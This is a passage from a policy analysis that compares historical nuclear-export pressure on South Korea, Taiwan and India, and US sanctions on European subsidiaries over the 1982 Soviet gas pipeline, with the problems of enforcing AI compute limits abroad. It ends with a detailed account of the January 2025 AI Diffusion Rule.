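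Washington had no direct control over the French contract. Its main leverage was Kori 2, a power reactor that South Korea wanted to buy from Westinghouse. The purchase depended on the Export-Import Bank, a US government bank that finances American exports. *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, a State Department memo by Habib, Vest and Lord from the summer of 1975, puts the financing at $249 million, made up of a $132 million loan and $117 million in credits and guarantees. In March the congressional auditors at GAO had listed a pending Korean loan of about $79 million, so the request apparently grew. The chairman of the House subcommittee responsible for the bank wrote in June that financing would be "most inadvisable" unless South Korea gave up the plant.

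Saint-Gobain had spent about $4 million, and the French had said they would not object to cancellation if someone reimbursed the company. By refusing to cancel, South Korea would be risking $249 million in American financing to avoid a loss about one-sixtieth that size. In their memo *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, National Security Council officials Lodal and Elliott looked for a way for Washington to pay the $4 million but found none that Congress would not regard as "buying them off".

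South Korea still refused twice to cancel the plant. Kissinger had been slow to approve the American demand, and his staff suspected that he was reluctant to put "undue pressure on an already uncertain ally". When the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, delivered it, Korean officials replied that the plant was for research and that Japan was buying a much larger one from France without American objection. In October the acting foreign minister told Sneider that cancellation was impossible.

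In their November memo Habib and Lord recommended explicitly threatening to withdraw the $249 million request. They did not want to threaten existing fuel contracts, the security relationship, or all private American nuclear trade with South Korea. They were cautious partly because French companies were discussing the sale of two reactors, which could displace later American sales and perhaps Kori 2. Strict American terms had already helped West Germany win the Brazilian market. Lodal and Elliott warned in an earlier version of their memo that if the other suppliers agreed on looser rules, the American nuclear industry could demand the right to export on the same terms.

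Canada was as important as the loan. It was also selling South Korea a reactor, and the deadline for signing that deal was January 26, 1976. Twelve days before the deadline, Sneider met South Korea's deputy prime minister, and he described the meeting in a cable that the State Department (1976) relayed to its embassy in Ottawa. The minister said his government had come a long way toward canceling but needed more time, and that it would blame Washington if Canada refused to sign. Sneider replied that Canada made its own decisions and competed with the United States in the reactor business.

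South Korea canceled the French contract that month. Korean foreign ministry documents support the American account, as Yoon (2008) reported in *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons* when the ministry released them. Project 890 continued until December 1976 and missile work resumed in September 1977, although Kissinger had agreed with the Canadian foreign minister that their governments had delivered a "knockout blow", according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*. But by June 1978 the CIA found no evidence of weapons design or of any attempt to acquire reprocessing.

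The Westinghouse loan clearly mattered, but it is hard to say how much of this it achieved, because it was one of several pressures that arrived within a few months of each other. Choi and Lee give much of the credit to the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, who wanted American missile technology and held up approval of the plant. In December 1975 Saint-Gobain's subsidiary told the Koreans about the delay, and they eventually concluded that France would not honor the contract. Hayes and Moon put more weight on renewed American military commitments and on warnings that the program threatened the alliance. They add that Project 890 was performing badly.

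### Taiwan's research reactor

Taiwan, an American treaty ally until the start of 1980, also had a state-run weapons program. It began at the military's Chungshan Institute, according to Thinking Taiwan's *Taiwan's Nuclear History*. The reactor that worried Washington belonged to the state-run Institute of Nuclear Energy Research. It was a research reactor supplied by Canada, similar to the one that had produced the plutonium for India's 1974 test.

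The American companies General Electric and Westinghouse supplied all six power reactors that Taiwan built in this period, and those reactors needed enriched uranium from the United States. Taiwan was less able than South Korea to turn to other suppliers, because most governments had stopped recognizing it during the 1970s. Carrying out a threat to end civil nuclear cooperation would therefore have endangered the island's electricity supply.

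In 1976, under pressure from the Ford administration, Taiwan's cabinet publicly declared that it would neither develop nuclear weapons nor obtain reprocessing technology. In April 1977 the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, told President Carter that Taiwan had closed a heavy-water reactor project and a laboratory for handling radioactive material, according to declassified documents described by the Taipei Times (2007).

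Even after that, American officials secretly confronted Taiwan over its nuclear activities in 1976, 1977 and 1978, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*. A declassified State Department cable shows that the United States would let Taiwan continue paper studies of a heavy-water reactor but go no further without American agreement, and that it required Taiwan to stop separating americium from plutonium. The American embassy still concluded in 1978 that Taiwan was keeping the weapons option open, according to the National Security Archive.

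The embassy was right, as the research reactor went back into operation and weapons-related work continued into the 1980s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of the nuclear institute and a CIA informant, left for the United States with evidence of the program. Washington then demanded that Taiwan shut the reactor down for good, and Taiwan did. Dependence on American fuel had made Taiwan willing to promise restraint in 1976, but the United States secured that restraint only twelve years later, with the help of an informant's evidence.

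### Consent rights and conditions on chips

Under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the United States can export reactors and fuel only to a country that has signed an agreement on how it will use them. Since 1978, the standard terms required in new agreements have barred the partner from reprocessing the fuel, enriching it further or passing it to another country without American consent. The same terms cover any plutonium that forms in the fuel. If a partner without nuclear weapons tests a nuclear device, the United States can demand the material back. When South Korea later sold the UAE a reactor derived from an American design, American export controls continued to apply to it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. and South Korean Cooperation in the World Nuclear Energy Market*. The foreign direct product rule works in much the same way for chips.

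Consent rights were less firm in 1975. The American agreement with South Korea, in force since 1973, did not clearly give Washington a veto over reprocessing. State Department officials sent Seoul a document interpreting the agreement as granting one. They planned to support an export license for the next fuel delivery to Kori 1, another Westinghouse reactor, once Seoul confirmed this interpretation. South Korea accepted what Lodal and Elliott privately called "our tortured interpretation". The veto covered only fuel from American-supplied reactors, but Canada obtained the same right over fuel from the reactors it supplied. With both vetoes in place, the French plant could legally have reprocessed very little fuel.

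The conditions that BIS attaches to chips look similar, but they are weaker in several ways.

| | Nuclear fuel under section 123 | AI chips under export rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the condition | The host government | Usually the buyer, as part of a license |
| Closest allies | Need an agreement like everyone else | Mostly need no license, so face no license conditions |
| What the condition follows | The fuel and any plutonium made from it | The chip, but not automatically the model it trains |
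| Who checks | International inspectors | The license holder, through its reports, and BIS |
| If the supplier stops deliveries | The reactor runs short within a year or two | Installed chips keep running for years |

The last row matters most after a breach. A chip buyer needs no reloads, but a power reactor of the Kori type replaces about a third of its fuel every 12 to 18 months, so its supplier has a regular opportunity to object. Governments can give up much of that opportunity by licensing many reloads at once. Westinghouse later applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a single license to send Kori 2 its first load of fuel and 40 reloads.

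An agreement on an AI limit could copy the first row of the table. If allied governments consented in advance to conditions on the chips in their territory, Washington would not have to impose its rules on an unwilling host after a dispute had begun. Washington would probably have to offer every ally similar terms. The comparison with Japan came up in nearly every conversation Burr describes, and Sneider reported that the difference in treatment "clearly sticks in Korea's craw".

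### India's Tarapur reactors

General Electric built two power reactors at Tarapur, north of Mumbai, which began operating in 1969. The United States had agreed in 1963 to supply their fuel for thirty years. The plutonium for India's 1974 test came from a different reactor, which Canada had supplied and which used American heavy water. India had not broken the rules on the Tarapur fuel.

Congress changed the rules anyway with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. After a grace period, the act barred fuel exports to any country without nuclear weapons that did not open all its nuclear facilities to international inspection. American law counted India as such a country. India refused the inspections, arguing that a new American statute could not override an existing agreement. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined to license two more shipments. Carter overruled it, and the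 Senate upheld his decision by two votes. Later shipments would clearly face the same fight.

In 1982 the United States and India agreed that France would supply the fuel instead. Washington welcomed this because it avoided an outright breach of the 1963 agreement and kept international inspectors at Tarapur. France stopped supplying it in the early 1990s, when it adopted a similar inspection rule, and China and then Russia took over. The reactors kept running throughout, and India never opened all its facilities to inspectors in return for fuel.

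American companies bore much of the cost. General Electric had built India's first nuclear power station, but for decades afterward no American company built another there. India built most of its later reactors itself, on a design derived from Canada's, and bought others from Russia. After Tarapur, other governments also had reason to doubt American fuel contracts. Foreign customers might come to doubt a hyperscaler's contracts in the same way if Congress imposed a compute cap on contracts they had already signed.

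India kept the spent American fuel in storage for decades and did not reprocess it without American consent. Washington had lost its influence over India's nuclear program as a whole but kept some control over the fuel it had delivered.

### Does dependence lead to restraint?

American sanctions have rarely stopped a nuclear program that was already under way. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller argues that the threat of sanctions works before a program begins. After Congress made sanctions close to automatic in the late 1970s, governments that depended heavily on the United States for trade or security mostly stopped starting weapons programs. The governments that went ahead and were sanctioned had the least to lose.

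Miller tests this argument with statistics on countries from 1950 to 2000, a list of American sanctions episodes, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. The results fit the argument but can be read in other ways. Deterrence is hard to observe, because a program that never began leaves few records. Most countries also joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the same period. And governments that depend on trade may avoid nuclear weapons without anyone threatening them. Etel Solingen makes a version of this case. In Choi and Lee's summary, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan relied on an American-led world market, and a bomb was not worth the risk of losing access to it.

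In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gene Gerzhoy (2015) uses archives about West Germany to argue that its leaders wanted nuclear weapons of their own and gave them up because the United States threatened to withdraw its military protection. Such a threat works only if the ally depends on its protector militarily and believes that the protection will continue if it complies. The main objection is that this is a single case, and historians disagree about how seriously West Germany wanted a bomb.

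South Korea partly fits Gerzhoy's account. Park received both warnings about the alliance and new assurances of American support, but in November 1975 the State Department deliberately left the alliance out of its proposed threats and relied on reactor financing. *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka 2018) compares several allies and finds that threats to the alliance achieved less than scholars had assumed, and that economic and technological dependence worked better at halting a program that had already begun. That finding is more encouraging for enforcement through companies, since allies depend on American companies for chips and cloud services. However, all three works study dependence on the United States as a country, and none tests whether having an American company run the facility helps.

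### Where the contrast with AI holds

No American company operated a bomb factory in any of these countries, so Washington could not shut down Project 890 by giving an order to Westinghouse. It had to change Park's mind, which took about fourteen months from the first serious warnings in late 1974, and France had not yet built the plant that Washington was trying to stop. If an American company operated an allied data center, Washington could order it to stop a training run, and might learn about the run from the company's billing records without needing an informant like Chang.

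Park wanted a bomb because he feared that American troops would leave, but an allied government that only hosts a private company's training run may care much less about the result and might be glad to let the Americans stop it. It would be less willing if it had sponsored the run or regarded the developer as a national champion.

As in AI, private companies were involved in nearly every nuclear case, supplying reactors, fuel, computers and reprocessing technology. The pressure on South Korea worked partly through a Westinghouse sale. But restricting companies could not replace agreement among governments. When Washington stopped an American supplier on its own, the customer went to France, and South Korea gave in only after Canada and France had joined the effort. American-designed AI chips are harder to replace than American reactors were because they dominate the market. An ally would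 have more choice of cloud operators, though most of them also depend on Nvidia.

Westinghouse's interests also differed from those a hyperscaler would have. According to Multinational Monitor (1984), an advocacy magazine critical of the industry, Westinghouse had lobbied the Export-Import Bank to lend to South Korea. By 1975 the company needed Park to cancel the French plant, or it would probably lose the loan and the sale of Kori 2. After he canceled, Westinghouse won the next four Korean reactor contracts while Washington pressed Seoul to buy American, according to Multinational Monitor (1982). The business Washington was trying to stop was French, so it never had to ask Westinghouse to give that business up. A hyperscaler ordered to end a customer's training run would lose the revenue from that run even if the ally cooperated fully, so its position would be closer to General Electric's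 in India.

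## The 1982 Soviet gas pipeline: American orders to subsidiaries in Europe

In June 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American-owned companies in Western Europe to stop supplying a Soviet gas pipeline that several allied governments wanted. Unlike Westinghouse in South Korea, these companies had to give up their own contracts. Their host governments backed the contracts, and equipment went to the Soviet Union anyway. Reagan withdrew the order in November.

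Hardt and Gold (1982) describe each side's position in *Soviet Gas Pipeline*, a brief for Congress. The pipeline would run about 3,000 miles from Siberia and roughly triple Soviet gas exports to Western Europe. The administration feared that NATO allies would come to depend on that gas and that Moscow would earn as much as $11.1 billion a year in hard currency. The Europeans wanted an alternative to OPEC oil, and their factories needed the orders during a recession.

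Reagan banned American sales of pipeline equipment in December 1981, after Poland's government declared martial law. The ban stopped General Electric (GE) from shipping $175 million worth of rotors and other parts for the stations that pump the gas. But European manufacturers already had some GE rotors, and the French company Alsthom-Atlantique had a license from GE to make more. On June 18, 1982, Reagan extended the ban to close these gaps.

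The extended rule applied to any company that Americans owned or controlled, wherever it was organized. A French company with an American parent now needed Washington's permission to sell the Soviet Union equipment made in France with French technology. The rule also covered foreign companies that used American technology under license, even if they had acquired it years earlier. *Taking Peacetime Trade Sanctions to the Limit* (Perlow, 1983) reports a Commerce Department estimate that the June rule affected 7 subsidiaries and 13 licensees.

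### Dresser France and the other suppliers

Dresser France, a French company with a contract for 21 compressors, had the earliest delivery date. Dresser Industries of Dallas owned almost all of it through a holding company in Liechtenstein, and told it to stop work. On August 23 the French industry ministry ordered it to continue, under a 1959 law that lets the government requisition a company's services to meet the country's needs. The same day, according to the court's order in *Dresser Industries, Inc. v. Baldridge* (1982), the parent and the subsidiary sued in Washington to prevent the Commerce Department from punishing Dresser France. A judge refused to intervene.

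On August 26 a ship left Le Havre for Riga with the first three compressors, which workers had loaded under police supervision. Two hours later the Commerce Department asked its own hearing commissioner for an order cutting Dresser France off from all American goods and technical data. The commissioner issued it that day.

It is not entirely clear whether the parent wanted its subsidiary to comply with the American controls, but Appleton (1984), who went through both sides' briefs in *Dresser Industries*, concludes that it supported the subsidiary's defiance. The head of Dresser's compressor group testified that he could have told Dresser France to obey or disobey the French order, and he chose to disregard the American controls. Government lawyers also accused Dresser France of encouraging the French to issue the order. A hyperscaler that stood to lose a large customer might be tempted to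 do the same, because an order from the host state would give it an excuse to offer Washington.

Over the next six weeks, manufacturers in three other countries shipped turbines, and the Commerce Department punished each of them.

| Manufacturer | American connection | Host government's support | First shipment | US order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dresser France | Subsidiary of Dresser Industries | Requisition order | 3 compressors | August 26 |
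| Nuovo Pignone, Italy | GE rotors | Public statement that contracts would be honored | 2 turbines | September 4 |
| John Brown, Britain | GE rotors | Order under a blocking law | 6 turbines | September 9 |
| AEG-Kanis, West Germany | Rotors made under a GE license | Public support from Chancellor Helmut Schmidt | 2 turbines | October 5 |

Dresser France was the only company in the table with an American parent, so the table contains only one test of Washington's power over a subsidiary. Britain protected several American subsidiaries that are not in the table. In early August its trade secretary, Lord Cockfield, used the Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980 to order John Brown and three American-owned companies to honor their Soviet contracts. In September the government ordered two more American subsidiaries, Walter Kidde and Andrew Antennas, to do the same.

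Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige estimated that the American penalties would cost Dresser France, John Brown, Nuovo Pignone and the French contractor Creusot-Loire between $75 million and $600 million each over three years, and American companies about $600 million. By early September Reagan had limited the bans to oil and gas equipment. Perlow explains that officials worried a full ban could severely damage John Brown, which was already in financial trouble, and embarrass Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher, one of Reagan's most valued allies.

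Reagan lifted the sanctions on November 13. He announced a "substantial agreement" with the Europeans to restrict credit to the Soviet Union and sign no new gas contracts while they studied other sources of energy. Three hours later the French foreign ministry said France was not a party to it. The administration had predicted that its ban would delay the pipeline by up to two years, but most of the experts Appleton cites expected a delay of months. The new line was carrying gas to Western Europe in 1984. In 1985 Congress restricted the President's power to use foreign policy export controls to break existing contracts.

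The dispute ended in a political settlement, so the American courts never decided whether the June rule could bind Dresser France. A Dutch court did consider whether a similar company had to obey the rule.

### Why the Dutch court treated Sensor as Dutch

Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent in Houston, had agreed to sell a French buyer geophones, instruments that detect vibrations in the ground and are used to search for oil. The buyer planned to send them to the Soviet Union, and Sensor said the American embargo prevented it from delivering them. On September 17, 1982, in *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV*, the district court in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver the geophones.

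The court found that Dutch law governed the contract. It accepted that a foreign law with a close enough connection to a contract can sometimes take precedence, but only if international law allows the foreign state to regulate the matter. States normally regulate conduct only on their own territory, and Sensor was acting in the Netherlands, so the United States needed an exception to that rule.

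The obvious basis for American jurisdiction was nationality, and the June rule in effect gave American nationality to any company that Americans controlled. The court instead considered Sensor Dutch because it was incorporated and had its seat in the Netherlands. It also relied on a 1956 treaty in which the United States and the Netherlands had agreed that, between the two of them, a company formed under either country's law is a company of that country.

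The United States has similar treaties with several other allies, including Japan. Three days before Reagan extended the embargo, the Supreme Court held in *Sumitomo Shoji America v. Avagliano* (1982) that a Japanese company's subsidiary was American because it was incorporated in New York, and so it had to obey American employment law. The Dutch court likewise treated an American company's subsidiary as Dutch because it was incorporated in the Netherlands, and held that it did not have to obey the American embargo.

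The Dutch court found that two other exceptions did not apply. One allows a state to act against conduct abroad that threatens its security or its credit, but the United States had imposed the embargo for foreign policy reasons. The other covers conduct with direct, harmful effects inside the state's territory, but selling geophones to the Soviet Union had no such effects in the United States.

In August the European Communities, the forerunner of the EU, had made much the same case in a formal protest, *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982). It cited *Barcelona Traction*, a 1970 judgment in which the International Court of Justice had emphasized a company's place of incorporation and registered office. Appleton is less sure that the judgment settles the matter. The case concerned which state may bring a claim on a company's behalf, and the court said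 that no single test had found general acceptance. In the Dresser case the American government argued for "the realities of actual control", which reasonably describes how a multinational works. But if control decides nationality, both the parent's government and the host state can claim the same subsidiary, and neither has a reason to give way.

The European Communities also objected to the idea that American goods or technology remain under American jurisdiction after they leave the country. The foreign direct product rule, which now covers Nvidia's chips in European data centers, is based on that idea. The Communities also noted that Congress had forbidden American companies to join certain foreign boycotts, so the American government understood why a government might not want others giving orders to its companies.

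Some of these arguments would be weaker against an AI limit. No European government had agreed to the embargo, so the Europeans could complain that Washington was replacing their trade policy with its own. A host state could hardly make that complaint if it had signed an AI limit and then protected a company that broke it. Washington could also describe a training run above an agreed cap as a threat to its security, an argument it had not made for the pipeline rule. Neither difference would make a subsidiary like Sensor an American company, though. A treaty limiting AI could settle the question more simply by having each host state accept orders to subsidiaries in advance.

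### The French administrator at Fruehauf

Courts can go further than ordering a subsidiary to deliver. In 1965 a French court temporarily removed a subsidiary from its American owners' control.

Fruehauf-France, a majority American-owned maker of truck trailers, had agreed to supply trailers to Berliet, a French truck maker that planned to export them to China. The United States had an embargo on China, and American officials began investigating. Fruehauf's international division then told Fruehauf-France to cancel the contract. Berliet refused to release the company, and Fruehauf-France's French directors, a minority on the board, went to court.

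Canceling could have ruined the company. Berliet accounted for 40% of its exports, the damages could have exceeded five million francs, and more than 600 French employees might have lost their jobs, according to Quimbee's case summary for law students, *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*. The commercial court appointed a temporary administrator for three months to run the company and complete the contract. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the appointment in May 1965, reasoning that judges should protect the company's interests, even against the personal interests of its majority shareholders. The US Treasury then let the matter drop because the American parent had lost control of the subsidiary.

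The French government did not have to seize anything. Private parties brought both Fruehauf and Sensor, and a developer whose cloud provider cut it off could likewise sue in a local court. The Fruehauf method would be easiest to repeat in a joint venture, where local directors or shareholders can bring the case. A wholly owned subsidiary may have no insider willing to sue.

### How blocking laws work

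A blocking law forbids companies to obey certain foreign laws and may also stop local courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on those laws. Under the British act of 1980, a minister who identifies a foreign measure as damaging British trading interests can forbid people who do business in Britain to obey it. Violations are punishable only by a fine.

The EU's version, Council Regulation 2271/96 of November 1996, applies without an order to each company. Its original list included two American laws from that year, which threatened foreign companies that used confiscated property in Cuba or invested in oil and gas in Iran and Libya. Companies must not comply with a listed law unless the European Commission gives them permission, which it can do if refusing to comply would seriously damage the company or the EU. They can sue to recover losses that the listed laws cause them. The regulation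 covers companies incorporated in the EU, including subsidiaries of American companies, but not those companies' EU branches.

A new American rule on compute would not be on the list. The Commission took two months to update the list for American sanctions on Iran in 2018. That is about as long as the 58-day training run calculated earlier, so a provider could obey Washington and stop the run before the regulation prohibited it from complying.

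The EU regulation has sometimes worked as a bargaining tool. In 2007 the Austrian bank BAWAG closed the accounts of about 100 Cuban customers because an American investor was taking it over. Austria opened proceedings under the regulation, and the bank obtained an exemption from Washington and restored the accounts. The American government had little to lose by exempting about 100 bank accounts, and it might be much less flexible about a large training run.

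The regulation did much less for European trade with Iran. After the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, the French oil company Total and the Danish shipping company Maersk were among the companies that left Iran, although the EU had added the American sanctions to the regulation's list. They had good reason to fear American penalties more than European ones. The French bank BNP Paribas had paid nearly $9 billion in 2014 for violating American sanctions, while Germany's maximum fine for breaking the blocking regulation was €500,000.

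*Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland* (2021) is probably the closest case to a cloud dispute. A subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom had canceled the telephone and internet contracts of an Iranian bank's Hamburg branch. The European Court of Justice held that a customer can challenge such a cancellation, and that the company may have to prove that it was not simply complying with American sanctions. But a national court must also consider whether forcing the company to continue would cause it disproportionate losses. Deutsche Telekom earned about half of its revenue in the United States. A hyperscaler's subsidiary could make a stronger argument about losses, since its parent is based in the United States.

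Diplomatic protest has protected companies even less. *Germany rejects U.S. sanctions against Nord Stream 2* (Sinha and Talmon, 2021) describes another Russian gas pipeline, which was almost complete by the end of 2019 and had all its construction permits. Germany said the American sanctions violated international law, but Allseas, the Swiss-based contractor laying the pipe, stopped work at once. Russian ships finished the pipeline in 2021. In 1982, by contrast, France and Britain gave individual companies direct orders, and France sent police to the dock. A host state that wanted a training run to continue would probably have to intervene as forcefully as they did.

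### What a host state could seize

Like Dresser's factory, a data center can't be moved abroad. The host state could requisition it, put an administrator in charge of the subsidiary, keep the electricity on and station police at the door to stop anyone from removing the chips. It could also threaten the hyperscaler with the loss of a site worth billions of dollars, a much more serious penalty than a fine of €500,000.

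Keeping the machines useful would be harder. By August 1982 Dresser France had drawings, parts and experienced workers, and said it already had all the American technology it needed for the Soviet order. According to *Electronic Publishing and Information Flows*, the American government ordered Dresser to restrict French engineers' access to design data on the parent company's computer. That could have hampered work on new designs, but the first three compressors were already finished.

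A hyperscaler's data center depends more on its parent company from day to day. Engineers in other countries may control the software that checks users' identities, assigns jobs to chips and installs updates. If so, the parent could stop a training run before an administrator could intervene. European governments are promoting sovereign clouds partly to reduce this risk. A developer that rents whole servers and runs its own software on them would also be less exposed than one that relies on the provider's tools.

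Even if the parent did not shut anything down, the local staff would have to keep a complicated machine running without the parent's help. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 Nvidia chips. Its software handled nearly all of them automatically, and only three needed significant manual work. A capable local team with access to the software and some spare parts might therefore finish a training run that had three weeks left, but it would have more trouble operating the site for years.

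The pipeline is a fairly good comparison for the separate problem of new chips. The GE rotors that John Brown and Nuovo Pignone had received before the embargo were like chips already installed, in that Washington could not easily stop companies from using them. For more rotors, the Europeans could turn to Alsthom-Atlantique, and the Soviet Union was developing its own turbines. Allied countries have no comparable substitute for Nvidia's leading chips. A government that seized a data center could finish the current job and still have made a poor long-term investment.

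A more recent seizure went badly for the host state for a similar reason. In September 2025 the Dutch government gave itself the power to overrule decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese parent, and a Dutch court soon suspended the Chinese chief executive. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's factory in China, which packaged most of the company's chips. Carmakers warned that they might have to stop production, and in November the Dutch government suspended its order.

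Washington could put similar pressure on an ally by withholding chips and software, but that would also hurt an American company and its customers. A hyperscaler's data center near London might serve hospitals, banks and government offices as well as the developer that broke the AI limit. Reagan narrowed the 1982 penalties to protect one struggling British engineering company, and a president would have far more reason to hesitate before cutting off a cloud provider that much of Britain relied on.

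## The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025: limits on where American companies could place compute

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It tried to settle the terms in advance, whereas the Reagan administration gave its 1982 orders after the American subsidiaries had signed their contracts. Under the rule, an American company could win approval to build data centers in most of the world without a license for each shipment of chips. In return, it would have to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, put no more than 7% in any one country outside a group of close allies and partners, and regularly tell BIS where its chips were.

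*The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests the rule may be "the most ambitious exercise of technological statecraft in modern history". But companies never had to follow it, because the Trump administration announced two days before the compliance date that it would not enforce it. The administration repealed most of the rule in November 2026.

### Three groups of countries

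BIS designed its earlier chip controls mainly to keep advanced chips away from China and other countries under an American arms embargo. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the text of the new rule, explains that officials expected the next generation of models to make biological weapons and cyberattacks easier, and thought thieves or smugglers might get hold of chips and models in any foreign country, even an ally. Officials also accepted that American developers might need some large clusters abroad. The rule therefore required a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, but made exceptions.

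The largest exception covered 18 allies and partners: Canada, five in Asia and the Pacific (Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand) and twelve in Europe (Britain, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland). A company with its headquarters and data center in these countries needed no license. It only had to sign a one-time certificate promising, among other things, not to resell the chips to companies from outside the group or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models.

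BIS said it chose countries that had taken steps against smuggling and whose companies would use AI in ways that served shared interests. The list only loosely matched US alliances. It included Ireland and Taiwan, which have no defense treaty with the United States, and omitted 19 of the 32 NATO members. Fortune (2025) named Poland, Israel, Switzerland and Mexico among the close partners left out.

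BIS kept its policy of refusing nearly all license applications for countries under an arms embargo. Every other country got an allowance for 2025 to 2027, and BIS would normally approve licenses until the country had used it up. BIS measured the allowance in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

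| Who could receive the chips | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer with small orders, per year, without a license | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One country, 2025–27 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One country whose government had given security assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One approved local operator in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One approved local operator in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

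A country's basic allowance was about 50,000 chips, which in the earlier calculation took 58 days to perform 10^26 operations. The rule also used 10^26 operations as its threshold for controlling the weights of advanced models. So a company that gathered most of a country's allowance in one place could have trained a model that BIS considered dangerous. BIS was counting on the best models needing much larger clusters by then.

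### Approved operators

A hyperscaler could not run its business on 50,000 chips per country shared with every other buyer. BIS offered large operators another route, called validated end user status. BIS would investigate a company once, and suppliers could then ship chips to its data centers without applying for a license each time. BIS had opened this status to data centers in October 2024, and the Diffusion Rule split it into two kinds.

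Universal status was for companies from the United States and the 18 allies and partners. One approval would let a company build in any country not under an arms embargo, if it gave BIS 180 days' notice before chips went to a new site. National status was mainly for companies from other countries, such as Emirati or Indian operators. It covered one country at a time and depended on an agreement between that country's government and Washington. BIS set the national limits so that each operator would stay about a year behind the cluster size needed for the most advanced models.

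If one company owned the chips and another ran them, both needed approval, so that BIS would not lose track of the company that controlled the chips.

The conditions of approval came close to regulating training itself. Under the regulation, reproduced in full in the AGORA database of AI laws as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a validated end user could not train a model with more than 10^26 operations outside the United States and the 18 countries without permission from BIS. It also could not rent out compute for such training to a company from outside those countries. The rule did not restrict ordinary use of a finished model or a limited amount of further training. The threshold would rise whenever someone published the weights of a more capable model.

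The rule would not have stopped the British developer's training run near London. The developer and the data center were both in an exempt country, where the rule limited neither the number of chips nor the size of a training run.

### A company with one million chips

The placement limits applied only to companies with universal status. These companies could place no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the United States and the 18 countries, and no more than 7% in any single country outside that group. American companies also had to keep no more than 50% outside the United States. An American company that owned one million H100s, with a combined TPP of about 15.8 billion, could therefore place at most 500,000 of them outside the United States, including at most 250,000 outside the 18 countries and at most 70,000 in any one country there.

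| Location | Limit | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| United States | at least 50% | at least 500,000 |
| United States and the 18 countries together | at least 75% | at least 750,000 |
| All other permitted countries together | at most 25% | at most 250,000 |
| Any one of those other countries | at most 7% | at most 70,000 |

The company could, for example, have put 550,000 chips in the United States, 250,000 across Britain and Japan, 70,000 each in the UAE and India, and 60,000 in Brazil. To use its full 25%, it would have needed sites in at least four of the other countries, since three countries at 7% each would hold only 21%.

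Because the limits were percentages, a company at a limit could expand abroad only if it also grew elsewhere. To have 100,000 chips in the UAE instead of 70,000, it would have needed about 1.43 million chips in total. That would have required installing about 400,000 more chips outside the UAE, many of them in the United States.

The percentage limits favored the largest companies. At 7%, a company with two million chips could have put 140,000 in the UAE, but one with 200,000 chips could have put only 14,000 there. An Emirati company with national status could have reached 320,000 in 2027, which an American company could have matched only if it had about 4.6 million chips in total. A rule meant to keep control in American hands could therefore have left a local company with the largest data center in a partner country, although under closer supervision.

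It is harder to tell how much the limits would have changed the hyperscalers' plans. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that about 28% of the world's AI compute was outside the United States. Even if they had owned all the compute abroad, it would have been only 39% of their total, so as a group they were within the 50% limit. A single company could still have exceeded it, and the 7% limit was much more likely to constrain a large project in the Gulf or Southeast Asia.

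There were also ways around the limits. The limits applied to the chips a company owned, so if a local partner bought the chips and an American company ran them, the chips would have counted against the partner's national limit. An American company that wanted to build only in the United States and the 18 countries did not need universal status, and could have put most of its chips in Japan.

### What Washington would have seen

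Every February and August, a validated end user would have had to give BIS a count, by facility, of the advanced chips held by it, its parent and its subsidiaries. The count would have included chips received but not yet installed, and chips that had broken, gone missing or changed hands. A company with universal status would also have had to tell BIS 60 days before moving chips between countries under that status, and BIS could have required a license for the move.

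This would have given BIS information about the closest allies, where it can seldom attach reporting conditions to a license. Because the count covered the whole company, a hyperscaler that wanted to expand in India would also have had to report on its data centers in Britain. BIS would have learned how many chips the company had there without asking the British government or opening an investigation.

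BIS would have learned most about companies with national status. They had to list their customers twice a year and show that they could prove their chips had not left the country, for instance by measuring how long signals took to travel to secure servers nearby. Universal operators did not have to submit regular customer lists, and nobody had to report each large training run. All validated end users had to tell BIS if they broke a condition, keep records for five years and open their records and facilities to BIS auditors.

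The rule's security conditions required data centers to meet FedRAMP High, the most demanding standard security level for cloud services that handle unclassified US government data, and to have an outside assessor certify this every year. Operators had to keep the weights of the most advanced models on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave those machines. They also could not depend on advanced Chinese chips.

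Operators also needed procedures to "address and prevent seizure of chips". A host government could seize them, as France requisitioned Dresser's compressors, but BIS did not explain what a company should do if the police came to take the chips. The company might have locked the machines from abroad, but the rule didn't require that.

If a company broke the conditions, BIS could withdraw the company's status in one country or worldwide and refuse it more chips. The chips it already had would have kept running, as with ordinary export controls. But a hyperscaler that cheated in one partner country would have risked its chip supply in every other country where it needed a license, a stronger threat than BIS can usually make over a single data center.

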